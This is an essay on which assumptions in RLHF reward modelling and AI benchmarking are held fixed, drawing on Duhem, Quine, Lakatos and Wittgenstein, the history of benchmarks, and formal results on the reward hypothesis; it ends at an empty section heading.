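# Which assumptions in reward modelling and AI evaluation are held fixed and resist empirical testing

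## What it means to hold an assumption fixed

Developers use numerical scores both to train AI systems and to evaluate them afterwards. A standard way to train a chat assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices, which is a second AI model that gives any answer a single score. Next, they adjust the assistant, which the technical literature calls the policy (a rule that turns a request into an answer), so that its answers score higher. After training, they evaluate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with other tests such as user surveys.

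Every link in this chain depends on assumptions: that raters can recognise a good answer, that their choices reveal something a score can represent, that a higher score goes with a better answer even when the answer is unlike any the raters read, and that a benchmark score reflects ability outside the benchmark. Engineers check some of these assumptions all the time and hardly check others. A few have failed a test and are still used every day. Philosophers of science have studied protected assumptions for more than a century, mostly in physics, and an invented case can show how their ideas apply here.

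### A score that rises while users grow unhappier

Suppose that a company trains a new version of its assistant with RLHF. During training the average score from the reward model climbs from 1.0 to 2.5. The company releases the new version, and a month later the share of users who call themselves satisfied has dropped from 71 to 64 per cent. The company had expected a rise. Something it believed is false, and the candidates include at least these:

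- The raters. They were contractors with about a minute for each pair, and they may have favoured long, confident answers that annoy a person with a job to finish.
- The scoring formula. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. It gives each answer one score for everybody, which hides a split between users who want detail and users who want two lines.
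- The reward model. It learned from answers that the old version wrote and may misjudge the new version's answers.
- The optimiser, meaning the procedure that adjusts the policy. It may have raised the score on common requests and damaged the assistant's handling of rare ones.
- The user survey. Perhaps the company put up its price that month, or the release drew in new users with harder requests.

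Any one of these would account for both numbers. The company could hire fresh raters to compare old answers with new ones, but this would narrow the possible explanations only with the help of further assumptions. If the fresh raters prefer the new answers, the company may conclude that the answers improved and the survey was misleading, but only if these raters judge as users do, which is one of the points in doubt. If they prefer the old answers, the reward model may have wrongly predicted the original raters' preferences, or the two groups of raters may have different standards.

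### The Duhem–Quine point

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. To derive a prediction from the hypothesis, she has to add beliefs about her instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, she learns only that the hypothesis or at least one of these beliefs is wrong. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), a paper on neural networks as models of the brain, writes out the logic. In the naive version, a theory T predicts an observation O, so if O does not occur, T is false. In the full version, T predicts O only together with further assumptions, A1 to An, so if O does not occur, it follows only that at least one of T and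 these assumptions is false.

T is the theory under test, and O is the observation it should lead to. The A's are auxiliary assumptions, the supporting beliefs that connect the two. In the company's case, T is the idea that training on people's preferences produces an assistant they like better, O is the rise in satisfaction, and the A's are the five items on the list.

The history of astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the belief that there were only seven planets. The calculations of Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again kept the theory, proposing a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan didn't exist; Newton's theory was wrong, and no one explained the orbit satisfactorily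 until Einstein. In both cases, logic alone could not have shown astronomers whether the error was in the theory or in their beliefs about the planets.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He argued that we can only test our beliefs against experience as a group, so "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of the others, and no statement is immune to revision. Quine thought people prefer to disturb the system as little as possible, which is why a company that gets a surprising survey result doubts the survey well before it doubts arithmetic.

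Some writers concluded from this that interests or power must settle what evidence leaves open. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that they had inferred a strong claim from a weak one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His objection seems right here. The company can logically keep any item on its list by giving up another, but if most of the dissatisfied users complain about the price, it would be silly to blame the scoring formula.

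### A core that researchers agree to protect

The philosopher Imre Lakatos took the astronomers' habit of protecting Newton's theory as a model of how science works. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) describes research as a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and keep the core, which is "irrefutable" by their own methodological decision.

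Lakatos used to give an imaginary example in his lectures. A planet deviates slightly from the orbit that Newton's laws predict. The Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope finds nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never blames Newton's laws. Lakatos meant this as praise, because each step commits the Newtonian to something new that an instrument might detect.

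The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* distinguishes two reasons why a hard core escapes refutation. Researchers are reluctant to give it up, and on its own it often predicts nothing. Newton's laws, for example, predict nothing about tonight's sky without the positions and masses of the planets. Both reasons plausibly apply to RLHF's central idea that a score fitted to people's preferences is a suitable target for training. This idea predicts the result of a survey only when combined with claims about the raters, the formula and the optimiser, so researchers can blame those claims if the prediction fails.

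For Lakatos, whether it is reasonable to protect an assumption depends on what the repairs predict. If the company blames hurried raters, it should expect raters given ten minutes per pair to reverse some of their choices, and it can test this. A programme is progressive if its repairs keep adding testable content and, at least occasionally, some of the new predictions come true. If the company blames the raters one quarter and the survey the next, always after the event, its programme is degenerating. Paul Feyerabend pointed out that, because this standard sets no deadline, a defender can always ask to wait a little longer. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) adds a neutral category for programmes that can't get the deciding data because of outside obstacles. He argues that nobody can yet say whether these programmes are any good.

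Thomas Kuhn had already made a stronger case for commitment in *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963). He argued that a scientist who has taken a framework on trust, largely from textbooks and worked problems, can spend years on narrow puzzles without reopening first principles. Because she also knows in detail what to expect, she notices when something goes wrong. Karl Popper, the best-known advocate of refutation, conceded part of this in a footnote that Lakatos quotes, saying that without some dogmatism researchers would drop a theory before they had found out its strength. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) applies the word to its own field, and counts among the dogmas the reward hypothesis, the claim that reward maximisation can express any goal. The paper then partly withdraws the charge, since the hypothesis was openly proposed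 as a hypothesis and led to much good work.

### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein also wrote about fixed assumptions in *On Certainty*, and *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) goes through the main passages. In sections 96 to 99, Wittgenstein compares our beliefs to a river. Some propositions have hardened into a bed that channels the others, and over time the bed can shift. So people may test a proposition at one time and use it as a rule for testing at another. A benchmark's answer key can change roles in this way. While its makers are writing it, they check each answer. After publication, when a system disagrees with the key, people count that as the system's mistake without rechecking the key each time. If enough errors in the key come to light, people check it again.

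Wright illustrates such a rule with a bowl of fruit. If you count thirteen satsumas, then seven bananas, then twenty-one pieces in all, you will decide that you miscounted or that somebody slipped in another piece, rather than that thirteen and seven might make twenty-one.

In sections 341 to 343 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that our questions and doubts depend on exempting some propositions from doubt, as a door depends on its hinges. He denies that we exempt them merely because we lack time to investigate everything: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." To ask whether its survey was fair, the company has to trust something else, such as its records of which user had which version.

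Scholars disagree about what hinges are. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, sees them as unreflective ways of acting that look like beliefs only when a philosopher writes them down. This reading fits engineering practice fairly well. A team might never state that the majority of raters is right, yet its software treats the majority vote as the correct label. Penelope Maddy, in *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, doubts that Wittgenstein was a hinge epistemologist at all.

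The three views differ in how they treat, for example, the assumption that the answer most raters prefer is the better answer. For Quine it is a belief like any other, perhaps nearer the centre of the web of belief than a survey result, and people may revise it whenever that makes the whole web fit experience more simply. Lakatos would ask whether researchers have decided to shield it from refutation, and would let them continue as long as this leads to new predictions. Wittgenstein would ask whether anybody could doubt the assumption without relying on it. If "the reward model made an error here" just means that it disagreed with the raters, then every doubt about the reward model depends on trusting the raters. Carter brings the views closer together by reading Lakatos's protected principles as rules of method, which are useful or useless but neither true nor false.

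### Measurement plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a more practical scheme. They adapted it from the theory of psychological and educational testing, and it fits in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement, here the benchmark scores of a set of models F. A stands for the assumptions, which are validity conditions, and I for the conclusion (the inference) that somebody wants to draw. The line reads "the measurement and the assumptions together imply the conclusion". Even a modest conclusion needs some validity conditions. To infer that a model will make errors at about the same rate on fresh examples of the same sort, it is enough that the test examples were not used to build the model, that they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that there are many of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka state that the independence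 condition is not directly testable. It guides data collection and limits the population to which the result applies. Claims about ability in general need further conditions.

Their procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list its conditions, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They wrote about benchmarks, but the procedure applies just as well to a reward score. Working backwards from a false conclusion leads to Duhem's problem. The company knows that the score went up and, if it trusts the survey, that users are not better served. At least one of the assumptions in A must therefore be false, but these results don't show which.

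### Four ways of resisting a test

An assumption on such a list can escape testing for quite different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

An assumption may be held fixed because no data of the available kind could test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with groceries. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I cannot tell from the total whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. I would need an itemised receipt, however many times I checked the total. Preference data have a similar gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding ten to every answer's score changes none of the predicted choices, so no number of further comparisons will show where zero lies on the scale.

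Other assumptions define the quantity measured. If the company decides that "quality" means whatever its raters prefer, no study can show that the raters are wrong about quality. Wright quotes a similar remark by Wittgenstein that a method of measuring length has to be in place before any statement of length can be correct or incorrect. One can still argue that the definition is bad, or measure something else as well, such as whether users finished what they set out to do.

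Some tests also rely on the very assumption they are supposed to test. The company's test with fresh raters does this if the worry is that raters in general judge differently from users. Section 250 of *On Certainty* describes the same pattern. In normal circumstances I am as sure that I have two hands as I am of any evidence I could offer for it, so looking at them adds nothing, and if I failed to see them I would suspect my eyes. The company could avoid the problem with a check that doesn't involve raters, such as using requests whose answers somebody can verify independently.

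Some assumptions go untested only because testing them takes money and time. The company could randomly assign users to the old or the new version, follow them for six months and record whether the advice they took turned out well. In section 343, Wittgenstein distinguishes his hinges from assumptions of this kind.

The same assumption can fit more than one of these descriptions. One team may treat "raters are right" as a definition, while another treats it as an empirical claim but has only circular tests for it. A team may also switch from one to the other without noticing.

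Resistance to revision is a separate matter, in which people keep an assumption after it has failed a test. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury did not move as Newton's theory required, but they reasonably kept using the theory because it worked nearly everywhere else and they had nothing better. The company might likewise time its raters, find that hurrying makes them choose worse answers, and still allow only a minute per pair because slower ratings cost too much. It may have good reasons for doing so, but it can no longer cite a lack of evidence.

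## How reward models and benchmarks became standard practice

Reward models combine ideas from control engineering, psychology and economics, and they carry assumptions from all three. Benchmarks spread because a funding agency wanted to know what the work it funded was producing.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the reward model to three older ideas.

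Control engineers write what they want to minimise, such as a machine's energy use, as a formula called a cost, and look for the actions that make the total smallest. Richard Bellman's 1957 equation breaks this search into steps and suits environments whose rules don't change. Psychologists such as Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner studied rewards, which make an animal more likely to repeat what it did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, took its name from this work in the 1960s and turned the reward into a number that measures how good an action is. Economists study preferences, which are comparisons of which option a person would rather have. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions.

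RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. It collects preferences, converts them into a number, calls the number a reward and maximises it with methods designed for costs. A cost or reward function always gives the same number to the same action in the same situation, but people's preferences drift and depend on such things as how a screen displays the options. An engineer can often work out which behaviour has the lowest cost, whereas no one can write down the best answer for a model of human preferences.

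### Four assumptions and six presumptions

Lambert and colleagues list ten premises that RLHF took over from this history. They call four of them assumptions, because an academic literature states and supports them. In their plainest form they are:

1. **Human preferences and goals exist.** Philosophers have discussed the idea since Aristotle. Some behavioural economists doubt it, and suspect that "preference" is a convenient label for habits of mind, social norms and legal limits.
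2. **All preferences and goals can be measured as quantities.** Jeremy Bentham thought that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey gave the idea its first quantitative treatment in 1931. A minority of economists object that people also have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker does who wishes she didn't want cigarettes.
3. **A higher reward means better behaviour.**
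4. **Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions.** There is a best way to behave, even if nobody has found it.

The other six are presumptions, which engineers follow in practice and seldom state:

1. **A finite amount of data is enough to reach the optimum, even in a complex environment.**
2. **Shifting preferences do no harm.** People change their minds over time and from one setting to another, but a fixed reward remains a good target.
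3. **Comparisons between pairs are an adequate basis for human values.** Someone who keeps picking the better of two answers reveals what matters to her.
4. **One model can represent many people.** It makes sense to add up different people's satisfaction and compare it, which economists have long disputed.
5. **The only preferences in the reward model are those in the collected data.** Developers build reward models out of language models, however, and these have already picked up biases from the text they learned from.
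6. **Training absorbs preferences evenly.** It learns as much from raters' choices about healthcare as from their choices about food.

The items differ a good deal in how testable they are. To test the fifth presumption, a laboratory could build reward models from several language models, train them all on the same comparisons and see whether their scores differ. Lambert and colleagues suggest similar experiments. Such an experiment could not settle the first assumption, because people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a preference.

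### From control problems to chat assistants

Early work on RLHF dealt with control problems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents using people's judgements of the agents' behaviour, so nobody had to write the reward by hand. A year later Jan Leike and colleagues proposed scaling this up. They claimed the method would work for any ethical outlook, any user's preferences and any legal framework, if people supplied enough feedback.

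Researchers then applied reward modelling to language models. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose from batches of four texts. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs and focused on summaries. By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had a model that answered general questions, an advance that Lambert and colleagues attribute mainly to a bigger model and more human data. Ouyang's raters scored and ranked groups of answers. Developers often split such rankings into pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, which are easy to train on but don't record how strong the preference was.

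Researchers argued openly for some of these choices. They learned the reward from people because they couldn't specify it, and Leike and colleagues put their claim of neutrality in writing, where others could dispute it. Researchers inherited much of the rest from existing tools. The Bradley–Terry model, which links choices to scores, dates from 1952. The training methods come from games and robotics, where a system takes many actions and a discount makes distant rewards count for less. A chat model under RLHF writes an answer, gets one score and stops, so developers treat the whole answer as a single action and switch the discount off. Researchers had shown that the methods were useful in environments with fixed rules and in tasks with a single reward formula, but not in other cases. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, infers a reward from behaviour and so faces nearly the same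 problem. Papers on RLHF hardly mention it, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to the path by which engineers happened to reach a stable method.

An engineer might object that she believes none of the ten premises and claims only to have made the assistant more useful, not to have captured human values. This is a fair description of the field. Lambert acknowledges in *The Nature of Preferences* that, in practice, people study RLHF by whether it improves performance on specific skills. The 2023 paper gives the working rule as "the reward model is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task", and notes that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. But to apply this rule, the engineer has to know whether the assistant got better, and she will probably use a benchmark to find out.

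### The common task framework

In 1959 Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a PhD thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that he also mailed his data to other researchers. The practice saw some use in the 1960s but little in the 1970s, according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

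DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and AI's main funder in those years, gave large grants to a few eminent people and asked for little in return. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history commissioned by DARPA, in which programme managers without technical expertise judged projects by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. Researchers made extravagant promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. By the late 1980s, researchers had failed to keep these promises and most of the funding was gone.

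Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in 1985. Each team would write a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would count the words the program got right on recordings the team had never heard. The winner would get the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. One researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade. DARPA named the competition format the common task framework.

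Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from examples, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won easily. Everyone knew that the measure was crude, since it ignored meaning and counted errors in vital and trivial words equally. Even so, two years of contests settled the dispute between the two approaches, which qualitative debate had failed to do.

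This approach spread to other parts of AI. Around this time, a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, according to Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Researchers began to run competitions without DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them.

### ImageNet and the iron rule

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, and it held about 1.3 million at the time of its best-known contest, in 2012. A neural network called AlexNet won that contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989, but it was far larger. Training on graphics cards let its makers use 60 million adjustable numbers, up from about 10,000. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton,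 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the field, later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the revolution in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Deep learning had a poor reputation before AlexNet. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without benchmarks like ImageNet.

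Machine learning adopted a norm that Hardt calls its "iron rule". As Freiesleben and Zezulka explain it, a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. It hardly matters how the inventor arrived at the method or whether anyone can explain it.

In 2017, while accepting a prize at a leading conference, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers trained networks by trial and error without understanding them. Yann LeCun objected angrily but didn't deny the lack of theory. He replied that giving up methods that work better just because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He took for granted that benchmarks had correctly identified which methods work better.

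### Why the parts stay in place

Once everyone uses the same test, there are good reasons not to change it. Systems can be ranked against each other only if they were all evaluated on the same test, so anyone who corrects it has to re-evaluate the old systems or give up the comparison. Laboratories have a similar reason to keep the reward model fixed when they change the optimiser, because if they replace both at once, they can't tell which made the difference.

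Comparability only partly explains why benchmarks became standard practice. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that AI developers choose to highlight, concludes that they serve more as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product than as standardised measurements. If developers pick whichever tests suit a release, they are not keeping tests fixed for the sake of comparison, though they still offer benchmark scores as proof.

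Alternatives also take money, time and work. ImageNet's labels were affordable only because they came from people hired through an online marketplace, at rates that could fall below the minimum wage. Judging a method by how well other scientists can use it takes months or years. A developer who wanted richer feedback than a choice between two answers would have to design a new task for raters and collect new data.

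Shared code and data make it even easier to keep the standard components, because a researcher can start work with them the same afternoon. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and a software ecosystem grew up around ImageNet.

Koch and Peterson report that a best-ever benchmark score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the major conferences, so the safest plan for a young researcher was to make a small change to the current leading model. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, criticises a "complexity premium" in which reviewers mistake large models and elaborate training for depth and undervalue small experiments that isolate one mechanism. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, gathered about 100 critical studies but did not automatically include papers that propose new benchmarks,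 because many of these discuss few or none of the underlying assumptions. The EU's AI Act now also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

### The monoculture thesis and the replies

Koch and Peterson argue that all this narrowed the field to a monoculture, in which one highly productive approach crowds out the others. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who had introduced the contests, and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew exponentially. Early papers also often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which method learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have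 largely replaced those plots.

The counts show that publishing narrowed up to 2018, but not that benchmarks caused it. In Koch and Peterson's own history, benchmarks coexisted with a wide variety of methods for some 25 years after the first contest. They explain that scarce data and computing power kept the methods about equally accurate, and that reviewers still cared about virtues other than accuracy. On this account, benchmarks narrowed the field only when one method could exploit far more hardware than its rivals and technology companies were willing to pay for that hardware. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds that large networks reinforce the reliance on benchmarks, because they are so opaque that reviewers find it hard to judge them by anything except a score.

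Koch and Peterson accept that deep learning was better at prediction, which could also explain why people adopted it. They object that it was worse at other things scientists value, such as explaining its results and working with little data or electricity, and that the contests did not score these. They expect other sciences to follow. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 deep learning and AI have grown faster than scientific output as a whole in the health, life, social and physical sciences, while regression, the classic tool for estimating how one factor relates to another, has stagnated or fallen behind. This fits their forecast, although biologists can use neural networks without adopting the iron rule.

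The best-known defences of benchmarks are not direct replies to Koch and Peterson. The statistician David Donoho, writing a few months before them in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), attributes fast progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and a challenge with a common score. Without a challenge, people explore data with no defined task. If code isn't shared, as in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, nobody can build on anyone else's entry. With all three in place, he thinks, researchers quickly and repeatedly change a method and measure the result. They can tell whether a change was an improvement because the task is fixed.

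Hardt lists the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they stifle creative work, and writes, "All of this is true." He still defends benchmarks because the field advanced by competing on them. His best evidence is that models that ranked higher on ImageNet also tended to rank higher on other datasets, although the scores did not carry over. This is good reason to believe the contests measured real progress. It doesn't rebut the criticism that benchmarks create a monoculture, since a test can rank every existing method correctly and still discourage people from working on a new one that would lose to them for its first ten years.

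Hardt also limits his defence of benchmarks to the past. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that researchers took benchmarks for granted without working out why they should succeed, and got away with it "mostly by sheer luck". Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, so a model may score well because it has seen similar questions. Developers now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

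## The assumption that a goal can be written as a single number

A developer who combines many benchmarks into one ranking has to decide how much each test counts. Anyone who trains a system on a reward faces the same decision before training starts, because the reward scores whatever the system does with one number, which has to reflect everything the developer wants. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated the underlying assumption, now known as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximizing, on average, the total of a single number, the reward.

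Some goals clearly fit the assumption. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing it, got a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. But Sutton's sentence covers all goals, and it contains the claims that the reward is one number rather than a list, that rewards add up over time, and that a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, so risk doesn't matter in itself. Its vaguest phrase is "well thought of", which could mean that the total reward ranks every possible behaviour as the person would, or only that maximising the total leads to the behaviour the person wanted.

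### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines each phrase of the hypothesis. A history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does, and a goal is a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over them. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, you always prefer the histories it tends to produce. A reward captures the goal if ranking policies by their expected total reward gives the same order. Later rewards may count for less in that total, and the reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the agent's latest experience.

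With these definitions, they prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, and the fifth is new.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between an apple and a banana, adding a penny to the apple would make them prefer it. Someone torn between justice and mercy may be neither indifferent nor have a preference, in which case a small bonus on one side would not settle the choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

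Transitivity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C, so circular preferences violate it.

Independence concerns gambles. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The economist Maurice Allais found choices that break this rule. In a common version, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, many of the same people go for the $5 million. Write u for how much a sum is worth to them. Taking the certain million implies, once the shared 89 per cent cancels, that

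0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Going for the $5 million in the other pair implies exactly the reverse. No assignment of numbers fits both choices.

Ordinary business targets can also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels a day as it can, with no more than 10 late on average. Plan A delivers 80 with 8 late, and plan B delivers 100 with 15 late, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A. Plan C delivers 50 with none late. If the firm tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C, it averages 65 parcels with 4 late. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it averages 75 with 7.5 late, which is within the limit. The firm therefore prefers the coin toss between B and C, even though it prefers A to B.

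The continuity axiom says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A hospital that puts patients' lives strictly before money breaks this axiom. Let A be a saving with no deaths, B no saving and no deaths, and C a death. Any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B. In 1953 Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, lists of numbers can represent the preferences if they are compared the way a dictionary orders words, with the second entry mattering only when the first entries tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends his result to sequences of decisions and identifies a simple condition under which the reward needs two numbers instead of one.

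The new axiom is temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience t in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but may not reverse or enlarge it. If the axiom holds along with the other four, the value of experiencing t and then a future h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t. Somebody who wants dinner to differ from lunch breaks the axiom. After pasta she prefers rice, and after rice she prefers pasta, so the earlier meal reverses her preference between the later ones.

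### A small task with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found tasks of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learning agent, Bob, and has to write a reward that ranks every acceptable policy above every other policy. In one example, Bob faces two situations and has two actions, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each situation.

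Suppose Bob alternates between a left room and a right room whatever he does, and each room has a red button and a blue button. Alice accepts either red on the left and blue on the right, or blue on the left and red on the right. A Markov reward depends only on which room Bob is in and which button he presses there. In the left room, the rewards are a for red and b for blue. In the right room, they are c for red and d for blue.

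| Bob's policy | Total for one visit to each room | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| red left, blue right | a + d | yes |
| blue left, red right | b + c | yes |
| red in both | a + c | no |
| blue in both | b + d | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting later rewards would rescale c and d without changing the argument. Alice cares about how the two presses relate, but the reward is assigned to each press separately. For the same reason, no Markov reward can capture the goal of moving across a grid in one constant direction, whichever it is, if the agent knows only its current position.

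Giving Bob a memory could solve the problem. If his situation includes the button he pressed last, Alice can reward him for pressing the other one. A later paper by Abel and his co-authors gives a simple procedure for adding such information, but Alice has to notice that it is missing.

Abel and colleagues also checked whether such tasks are rare by generating 200 random tasks for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward, and the share with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are tiny and artificial, so the shares are weak evidence about practical tasks. The paper's algorithm is more useful, because it efficiently constructs a reward for a given task or reports that none exists. A designer who knows a small environment completely can therefore test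 whether a reward can express her task. She can't run this test for a chat assistant, because nobody can list its acceptable policies. The paper also proves that some tasks have a reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

For chat assistants, the limit on memory matters less than the two-room example suggests. A reward model reads the whole answer before scoring it, so it can penalise a last paragraph that contradicts the first. The limit still matters when the goal concerns a user's conversations over several months but the reward model sees only one answer at a time. The assumptions of completeness, independence and continuity apply even to a single answer.

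### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

Whether the button task is a counterexample to Sutton's hypothesis depends on what "goal" means. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if a goal is one chosen behaviour, with a fixed action for every situation, a reward always exists. A reward of +1 for the chosen action and −1 for any other is enough. The hypothesis is then true but nearly empty, because the designer must already know the right action in every situation to write the reward, and so hardly needs it. If a goal is a set of acceptable behaviours, as it is for Alice, the hypothesis is false. If a goal is a full set of preferences, the hypothesis is true of those that satisfy the axioms.

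A reward may be unable to single out even one chosen behaviour if Alice cares about situations that Bob never reaches. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in such a situation. Any reward gives both the same total, so it can't rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by definition. The two policies produce identical histories, so under that definition they serve any goal equally well.

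A defender can deal with most counterexamples in a similar way. If the task needs a memory, she can enlarge the description of the situation. If the courier firm's target breaks independence, she can deny that it is a proper goal, and Bowling and colleagues write that such constrained problems "do not always respect our notion" of goals and purposes. They respond to the evidence that people make choices like Allais's by arguing that how people behave is separate from how their goals can be expressed, and that the theorem presumes goals that somebody can express rationally. These replies are consistent, but they mean that a survey full of Allais choices would count against the people surveyed rather than the hypothesis. The theorem is a proof, so it needs no data. It is useful because it sets out exactly what one has to believe about a goal before writing a reward for it.

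*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, concludes that the field often treats the hypothesis as a presupposition that frames all its other work. The paper compares this role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, the claim that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation. It proposes keeping the hypothesis but also using other languages for goals. This description seems fair, but the presupposition also lasts for a practical reason. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has little to do with which goals they can express. Markov rewards suit Bellman's method of breaking a long problem into steps, and many planning and learning algorithms build on that method. Researchers who stop writing goals as a single number may therefore lose the use of some of these algorithms.

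### Whether one reward is enough

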